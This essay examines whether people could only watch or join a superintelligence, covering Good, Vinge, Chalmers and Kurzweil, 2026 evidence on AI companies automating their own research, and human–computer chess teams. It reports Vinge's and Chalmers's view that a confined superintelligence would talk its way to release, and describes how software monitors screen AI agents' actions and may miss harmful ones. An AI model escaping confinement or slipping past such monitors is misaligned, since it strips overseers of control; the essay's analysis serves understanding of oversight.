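# After the technological singularity: whether people could only watch a superintelligence or join it

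## What the singularity is, and what watching or joining would mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become able to design better machines than people can. Each generation then builds a more capable one until the result is a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the most capable human in practically every intellectual task. The statistician I. J. Good published the central argument for it in the 1960s, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the idea in 1983. Some of those who find the argument convincing also conclude that once machines improve themselves faster than anyone can follow, people will only be able to watch the machines or merge with them.

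That conclusion combines a forecast about machines with a claim about people, and a reader who accepts the forecast can easily accept the claim without examining it. The writers who started the discussion disagreed about both.

### From Good's machine to Kurzweil's merger

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby, and only about a million of those years went to specifically human forms. Getting from the lizard to a baby would take many times more effort, and getting from a baby to "the baby Newton" would add only a small percentage. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that stage, Good expected science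 to advance far faster than ever before, and he thought that human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess the design principles of later ones, which ultraintelligent machines would all design. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's central argument at length. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity,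 it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century.

Vinge took over the runaway and doubted the docility. A machine of that kind would no more be a tool of humankind, he wrote, than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also widened the ways in which the event could come about, and listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

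- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that wake up together with their users;
- interfaces between person and computer so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

A superhuman computer would be separate from people, whereas superintelligence reached through networks, interfaces or biology would include at least some of them. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, a term that also covers raising people's ability by biological means. He suspected this would be much easier than building a separate AI, since in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. Even in 1993, he thought, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He had hoped amplification would also be safer,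 but he ended up unsure. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and a creature designed from scratch might be more benign than one with millions of years of deadly competition behind it.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window with about four years left. He based these dates mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. His forecast could fail, he wrote, if single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the largest computers of 1992 might have fallen short of a brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to sustain it.

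The inventor Ray Kurzweil treats merging with machines as part of the singularity. His essay *Reinventing humanity* defines the singularity as a period of change so fast that it irreversibly alters human existence, with a "merger of man and machine" at its centre. *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives his timetable. He predicts that AI will pass human level by 2029, and that in the late 2030s robots the size of red blood cells will enter the brain through its capillaries and wirelessly connect its top layer to artificial neurons in the cloud. He expects this to have multiplied human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, which he calls the Singularity.

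Kurzweil's confidence comes from the long growth in computing power per dollar, which by his count has risen some 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That record is about computers, so it gives much less support to a date for robots in the capillaries. By his own dates, machines would exceed people for most of a decade before anyone could join them by the means he describes.

### Three senses of one word

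Vinge and Kurzweil use "singularity" to mean different things, so arguments about it often go wrong. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted uses of the term into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that the curves of technological change are smooth enough to date future inventions fairly precisely. Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting a superhuman mind would take a mind at least as good. Yudkowsky remarks that to know where the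 chess computer Deep Blue will move, you must play at Deep Blue's level. The intelligence explosion school, that of Good and Yudkowsky, holds that intelligence produces technology, which can in turn raise intelligence, creating a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

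Yudkowsky complains that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's hardware curves to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both Vinge and Good. Vinge denies that anyone can predict that far, and Good's machines would have outpaced the old curve by then.

From here on, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence, because this is the sense that matters for the question of watching or joining. Accelerating change on its own contains no moment at which people drop out. The strong event horizon view holds that the world afterwards is wholly unpredictable, so anyone who accepts it cannot consistently claim that exactly two options will exist.

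### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

Good's reasoning takes up a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers turned it into an argument with numbered premises, so that a sceptic has to say which one is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three terms. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

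1. People will eventually build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. Superintelligence, or AI++, is therefore on its way.

Chalmers says the first step will happen "before long", meaning within centuries, and each of the next two "soon after", meaning within decades. All three steps are conditional on "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops the builders from using their abilities. Chalmers kept the time limits loose because tighter ones had a poor record. Both of Good's dates had passed, and Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021 in an article he later marked obsolete. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 somewhat above one half.

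Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise, that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and that such an emulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside for the moment whether the machine would be conscious.

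The extension premise, from AI to AI+, depends on people making the first AI with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but does not qualify, he points out, because better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation does not qualify either, because past a certain point a more faithful emulation yields the same brain. Machine learning does qualify, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

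The amplification premise, from AI+ to AI++, uses Good's own reasoning. AI₁ is the first system that surpasses its creator, AI₀. If AI₁ is significantly more intelligent than AI₀, it can create AI₂, which is significantly more intelligent than anything AI₀ could create. The same step leads to AI₃ and onwards. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

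Whether successive generations of AI reach superintelligence depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth will exceed 100 times human intelligence, the threshold Chalmers uses to illustrate superintelligence (log 100 / log 1.1 ≈ 48.3). If the first gain is still 10 percent but each later gain is half the one before, which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the total increase never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations follow.

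Chalmers grants that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He answers that even among humans, small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, and that Alan Turing's advantage made the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". One example does not show that the pattern would hold across generations of machines, and Chalmers claims only some plausibility for the thesis. He adds that speed could make up for part of the shortfall. If machines design the processors they run on and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next would take one year, the next six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Physical limits would stop the series at a finite speed, though perhaps one far beyond human speed.

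Another worry is that intelligence may not be a single quantity. Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't require it to be. It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and others that people care about. He leaves open how strong the link is. Explosive growth in programming ability might bring similar growth in scientific ability but improve wisdom much less.

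The remaining phrase, "absent defeaters", refers to anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly empty. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they would mean that the capacity never existed. Nuclear war and energy shortages are what he calls situational defeaters. Motivational defeaters are disinclination and active prevention. People might not want to build AI+, or might stop one another by law, money or force, and an AI+ might see no advantage in creating a successor, which was Good's worry about the selfish machine. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but finds it far from obvious that there will be any. When he raised the matter at the West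 Point military academy, the consensus among cadets and staff was that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

### Watching, joining and steering

If no defeater turns up, Chalmers sees four options for people: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people live on with little or no contact with the AI+ systems, perhaps because one side or the other inhabits a virtual world. In inferiority, people share a world with the machines but are the lesser party. In integration, people become superintelligent themselves, by enhancing their brains or by uploading, which means transferring their minds to computers. Chalmers prefers integration. He finds isolation unattractive and thinks inferiority may be unworkable.

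From here on, "watching" means that people live on unaltered but no longer make the decisions or discoveries that shape events. Isolation is watching from a distance, and inferiority is normally watching from close by. "Joining" means what Chalmers calls integration, in which people alter their brains, connect them to machines or copy them, and so take part in superintelligent thinking themselves. Extinction is neither, so the two terms cover, at most, the futures in which people still exist.

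Vinge's best case includes both watching and joining. He hoped that humans would become "their own successors", and that the "stay-behinds" who remained unaltered would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Since they would only appear to be masters, the stay-behinds would be watching. If they really were in control, they would be neither watching nor joining, because they would decide what the machines did while being inferior to them in every intellectual respect.

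Steering means that people stay unaltered and still decide whether superintelligence is built and what it does. The idea is as old as the argument for a singularity. In 1962 Good wanted a single machine, sooner or later, under the control of the United Nations, and in 1965 he wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile. Chalmers ends his quotation of that passage just before the condition, but he allows for steering elsewhere. One of his defeaters, active prevention, is a decision by people not to build superintelligence. If they do build it, he suggests giving the machines human-friendly values, making early systems averse to creating successors so that people can study each generation before the next, and keeping those systems inside a virtual world.

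Neither Chalmers nor Vinge expects such control to be easy. Vinge thought that laws against superhuman machines would only ensure that someone else got them first, and that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a weaker machine than its unrestricted competitors. He also doubted that confinement would work. He argued that a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would surely come up with "helpful advice" within a few years that led to their release. Chalmers agrees that a superintelligence that wants to get out almost certainly will. But Vinge also wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", as when a small push starts an avalanche. On both accounts, people have far more influence before the intelligence explosion than after it.

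The claim that people will be able only to watch or to join therefore contains three separate claims:

1. An intelligence explosion happens and ends in superintelligence.
2. Unaided people then contribute nothing that anyone needs.
3. Watching and joining are the only options left.

Any of these claims could be false on its own. Returns to intelligence might diminish, which would prevent an explosion. Or machines might improve explosively in some abilities but still have gaps in others. When Good's 1962 essay appeared, an editor of the volume added a note suggesting that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields, through clues from experiences that "are not translatable into machine language". And people with nothing to contribute might still be in charge, just as a factory owner who could not design any of the machines still decides whether the factory opens.

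Evidence on an intelligence explosion comes mainly from the AI companies that are now automating their own research. Chess teams of people and computers, Go players since 2016 and the mathematicians of 2026 show what unaided people still add once machines have passed them. Brain–computer interfaces, brain emulation and neuron replacement bear on whether anyone could join a superintelligence. The prospects for living beside one, or for delaying it, affect whether watching would last and whether steering is a real alternative.

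## AI companies automating their own research: whether an intelligence explosion is under way

People who expect a sudden intelligence explosion often argue from speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, the whole series fits into four years. Chalmers traces this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who made it in 1985, and quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996.

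The argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that the tenth doubling takes no more work than the first. In most industries it takes more, because researchers find the easy improvements early. If machines do their own research, whether their progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether their capacity to do the work grows faster than its difficulty.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

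Let r be the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input (all the research effort that has gone into the field so far). Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Suppose AI does all the research, and an AI twice as capable does twice as much of it in a month. The work then goes twice as fast after each doubling, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

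If the first doubling takes 12 months and r = 2, each later doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. The doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months and so on, which add up to a formal limit of about 41 months. With r = 1, the extra difficulty and the extra speed cancel out, and capability doubles every 12 months for as long as the process lasts. With r = 0.5, the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months, and progress slows even though machines do all the work. In each case machines design better machines, as Good expected, but progress accelerates only when r is above 1. Yudkowsky's series, in which every doubling takes half as long as the last, requires r to be infinite.

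A shortage of computing power can weaken the loop even if r is high. AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips, and making the AI more capable does not add chips. Suppose that a doubling of capability multiplies research output by only 1.41, because the rest of the work has to wait for experiments. With r = 2, each doubling would still take 12 months. With r = 1, the doublings would lengthen to 17 months and then 24. Progress would speed up only if r were greater than 2.

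### Whether AI research has crossed the threshold

Nobody has measured these quantities well. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated them from figures that AI companies and outside analysts have published. They ask when AI progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep speeding up without more staff or computing power.

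They measure software progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. By one estimate, efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at the leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have grown at about the same rate, so they put their equivalent of r at about 1, which is the border.

When r is 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research output to keep the pace steady. The paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from dozens of benchmarks. In its estimates, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from the AI company Anthropic, are one point apart.

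The real figure seems to be lower. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, so a fourfold increase comes to about 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. At 9 percent, with no new staff or chips, the doublings in the example above would take 12 months, then 16, then 22.

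Another estimate in the same paper reverses this result. It covers the whole of model development and has efficiency rising tenfold a year. Using it instead of the threefold figure raises r to about 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3) and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent a point, which 9 percent would exceed. But research effort may also be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower than calculated here.

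The paper concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is probably getting stronger. It notes that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

AI development could cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development more than others, which could produce a growth spurt that then stalls. If a training run has two stages of equal cost and AI makes one of them almost free, the whole run still costs about half as much as before. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double its speed. Experiments might be the tightest limit. By one estimate, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent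 to final training runs. Two of those colleagues, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had earlier tried to measure how far researchers' labour can substitute for experiments, but their results were inconclusive. In an extreme case, where better algorithms bring gains only in larger models, capability would stop rising once computing power stopped growing.

Revenue, by contrast, helps speed up AI progress. Better models earn more money, which companies can spend on chips and data to improve their models further. The authors think this loop is already operating inside individual companies, but they expect it to act more slowly than the software loop.

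An acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, games, much of mathematics and the tuning of training algorithms. They might therefore improve quickly at AI research but slowly at work with no clear test of success. Such a loop could meet the growth condition without producing superintelligence, which has to be broad.

### What Anthropic and METR found in 2026

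METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tracks AI progress with a measure it calls the time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks in a test, the result is only a lower bound, so the time horizon cannot show whether the newest models are improving faster than earlier ones did.

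Companies have begun to publish their own measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4 Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. For more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either led or did large portions of the task under close human direction. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

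IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at these numbers. Staff compiled about 15,000 research tasks from internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating, so Anthropic's models were rating their own role in the company. Even if the ratings are accurate, they don't show how much AI speeds up the research. A company could hand over a quarter of its tasks to AI and save little time if those tasks were already quick to do.

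According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would have without AI.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It published the results on 5 November, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises them. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

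The two findings are closer than they look because Anthropic's statement concerned only the effect of AI, whereas METR's 1.9 covers everything that sped up progress. If AI accounted for slightly more than half of the extra 0.9, it would have made research about 1.5 times as fast. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR published.

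That is still more than several informed observers had expected. Before METR's assessment, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

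Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup could show other developers how to go faster.

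Even if the figure of 1.9 is right, it does not show that an intelligence explosion is under way. If AI made researchers twice as productive and then got no better at helping them, progress would speed up for a while, then slow towards its old rate as improvements became harder to find. In an explosion, each new model would speed up research by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of building the next one. METR's figure compares progress before and after October 2025, and a single change of pace is consistent with either a temporary speed-up or an explosion.

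Some evidence suggests that the effect is compounding. METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If self-sustaining acceleration requires productivity to rise by roughly 15 percent for each point that a model's score improves, this doubling would be enough only if the newer model scored fewer than about five points above the older one.

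But the figure of 12 comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. The company's models improved only about twice as fast, so if staff really were 12 times as productive, something else must have held the company back. Waiting for experiments could explain part of the gap, and overestimation by the staff could explain the rest. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. That is probably the assessment's most important claim about whether an explosion will follow, and thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

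### Forecasts of its date and speed

Before any of this data existed, researchers mostly expected a slow transition. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, which received 170 replies from four groups. They asked respondents to suppose that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions after that. The median answer was 10 percent within two years of that point and 75 percent within 30. Among respondents from the list of the 100 most cited AI authors, the medians were 5 and 50 percent.

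The survey question assumed that machines would learn most professions before they advanced to superintelligence. AI companies are instead automating their own research first, so the advance that respondents had in mind may begin before machines have learned most professions.

More recent forecasts still vary widely. In an August 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without help. OpenAI aims to have an AI system working as a researcher by March 2028. After METR's assessment,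 thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

Clark's forecast and OpenAI's target are about automation, which doesn't guarantee acceleration. If r = 0.5, a machine could build its successor without human help, but each generation would still take longer than the last.

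In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that even the automation is near. He accepts that some systems already improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own programming software and tests each change on benchmarks, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. He compares this self-improvement with 70 years of attempts to create life from ordinary chemicals. Chemists can make many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another. He adds that people supply the objectives AI systems pursue, and asks what objective could have led a machine from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity.

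The comparison with chemistry is weaker than it seems, because chemists have to assemble a working cell from parts, whereas AI companies start with a research process that already works and hand over one task at a time to AI. Klainerman's point is stronger, because new concepts could stay scarce even as the rest of research gets faster. That scarcity would prevent an intelligence explosion only if AI progress depended on such concepts. If existing methods can be improved enough, machines could make a lot of progress without inventing anything comparable to general relativity.

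### What people still do in the research

AI research still needs people. METR found that human researchers remained in control at Anthropic and that most of the acceleration came from them using AI as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, AI working alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

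People often give choosing what to try next as an example of such a contribution, but the human advantage there has shrunk. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of people's research decisions with Claude's. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

People also check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. A company in that position can hire more reviewers, accept a slower pace, or let machines do more of the reviewing.

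Anthropic has already taken the last of these options in supervising its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most used internal platform. A person who gave each agent one second of attention would need 8 hours and 20 minutes. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that the agents made that month. At one second per decision, one person would need about 32 years without sleep to look at them.

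Software therefore does nearly all the checking. One monitor examines every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of those that Anthropic analysed. A second monitor examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

The people who read those 50 transcripts can overrule what the agents did, but they depend on software to choose the right 50. A person could in principle inspect any agent's work, and doing so at random would show how often the monitors miss something. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track whether their ability to oversee AI research keeps pace with its acceleration. The number of blocked actions isn't enough to measure this, because it leaves out harmful actions that the monitors let through.

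People also still decide what the research is for. During one week in July, Anthropic gave about 6 percent of its AI research computing power to safety work. Its managers don't need to be able to do the research themselves to change that share, so they would still have some control over the research even if machines came to lead most of it.

### How much time people would have

The three values of r from the worked example show how much time each kind of growth would leave. In each case the first doubling takes 12 months.

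| r | Gain in capability after three years | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 31 years | about 1,020 years |
| 1 | 8-fold | 5 years | 10 years |
| 2 | about 64-fold | 34 months | 40 months |

These are gains in software capability, and nobody knows how large a gain would produce superintelligence. The model also leaves out growth in computing power, which would shorten all the times, and physical limits, which would eventually stop the process.

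The Decoder describes three futures sketched by Anthropic that roughly match these cases. In one, progress stalls because the trends flatten or energy and chips run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. A stall would give people decades to adapt to machines not much more capable than today's. Schools could change what they teach, and workers could retrain within an ordinary career. There would still be some disruption as businesses kept adopting existing AI.

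In another scenario, efficiency keeps rising while people still control the direction, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. People would have years to make each adjustment, but they would have to keep adjusting indefinitely. If capability doubled every year, a law that took three years to pass would come into force when systems were eight times as capable as the ones lawmakers had studied. People could still correct their mistakes if they revised their rules about as often as the machines improved.

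The remaining scenario is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Cunningham and colleagues expect a rapid acceleration to make the transition harder and to outpace regulators and democratic procedures. Even a small technical lead could become a large difference in power between companies or countries, and developers would have less time to build safeguards before the next jump in capability.

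People might not recognise this future until it was well advanced. In the worked example, all three paths are identical for the first 12 months, and the next doubling takes 8.5, 12 or 24 months. With data as noisy as METR's, analysts could need another doubling or two to tell the paths apart. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that it may be difficult either to detect an extreme intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. With r = 2, capability takes 34 months to rise 32-fold and only six more to rise another 32-fold. Most of the time for deciding how to respond would pass while the machines were still improving slowly enough for people to follow.

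## Human and computer chess teams: how long a person adds anything to a stronger machine

Anthropic's researchers work with machines that already match or beat them at some of their tasks. Strong chess players have been in that position since the late 1990s, and their experience is easier to judge because every game ends in a result.

By 1993 chess programs could beat almost everyone. In his essay that year, Vinge asked how a person might use such a program "to get something even better" and proposed that some tournaments admit teams of people and computers. He hoped this would help intelligence amplification as much as admitting computers to tournaments had helped AI.

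### From advanced chess to freestyle

In June 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with both players using computers. Each had a PC at the board with a database of past games and an engine, a program that calculates moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. Kasparov called the format "advanced chess". He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but with them he only drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) put this down to the engines, which had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

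Six games are too few to establish that giving both players a computer makes them evenly matched. It did not in the 1999 match, when Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1, as The Independent's *Chess* column reported.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer, entered in two versions, with 16 and 32 processors, and both went out early, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). With four entrants left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet.

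Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a 2005 freestyle chess tournament using three ordinary PCs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. Some of the grandmasters in the field were rated 1,000 points higher, a gap that leaves the weaker player almost no chance without a computer. In the final, the amateurs beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had his own computers and help from a colleague rated above 2600.

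Kasparov concluded that a weak player who works well with a machine beats a strong player who works less well with one. The final is weak evidence for this, since Cramton and Stephen won only one of the four games and drew the rest. But they had also got through a qualifier and earlier knockout matches, so luck probably doesn't explain all of their success.

### What a person could add

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). For each move they picked candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from the moves their engines agreed on. They split the candidates between them, and when one found a strong continuation they went over it together, mainly by comparing the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had studied how each engine evaluated different kinds of position. They also tried to look beyond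 the engines' horizon, the depth at which a program stops calculating.

Stephen and his partner had done much of the work for the decisive game beforehand. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of games on Playchess. Each move added 15 seconds to a player's clock, so after 16 moves the pair had more time than they had started with, which they later used to explore plans. On move 23, nearly every engine ranked a pawn move first. The pair played a queen move instead, judging that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns.

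Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, directed a larger freestyle tournament nine years later. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) analyses a game from it that shows how much depends on which moves a person has the engine examine. Black could have won with a queen check, but his engines rated the position after it as a draw. After three and a half minutes he chose a rook move that led to an equal endgame. In later tests, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the win unprompted, and the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to give even a first hint of it. When a person entered the check and the next few moves by hand, Stockfish took about a minute to evaluate the position as winning for Black.

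Nickel points out that people also weaken a team by making operating mistakes, losing time reading the engine's output, and sometimes interrupting a calculation that would have found the key move. An engine playing alone calculates throughout its opponent's thinking time. Molina, who played in the same tournament, thought that 95 percent of the chess deserved the praise it got (*Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, 2014). The other 5 percent included games that players missed altogether.

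For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to assess 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and 849 by computers alone from the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish 4's preferred move, but they did slightly worse than the computers alone when ranked by average size of error. One explanation is that people helped their teams find the best move more often but also added some large mistakes.

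### How the advantage shrank

By 2007, a 32-processor computer playing alone had finished first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of a freestyle tournament (Nickel 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It came sixth in the ten-player final, which a husband-and-wife team won (Nickel 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

The 2014 tournament allows a more direct comparison, because its 30 players could choose before each round whether to team up with their engines or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, teams had played 96 games against lone engines, winning 24, losing 13 and drawing 59, a score of 55.7 percent. Part of their lead came from having the white pieces, and so the first move, in 54 of the games. With the colours split evenly, the same results would give the teams about 54.4 percent. Chance could also account for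 some of the lead, since 37 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 13 about one time in ten.

Twenty of the teams' 24 wins came with White. Nickel inferred that people helped mainly by exploiting an advantage from the opening, and added almost nothing without one. The teams won four games, lost four and drew 22 against a private engine from Abu Dhabi that ran on unusually powerful hardware.

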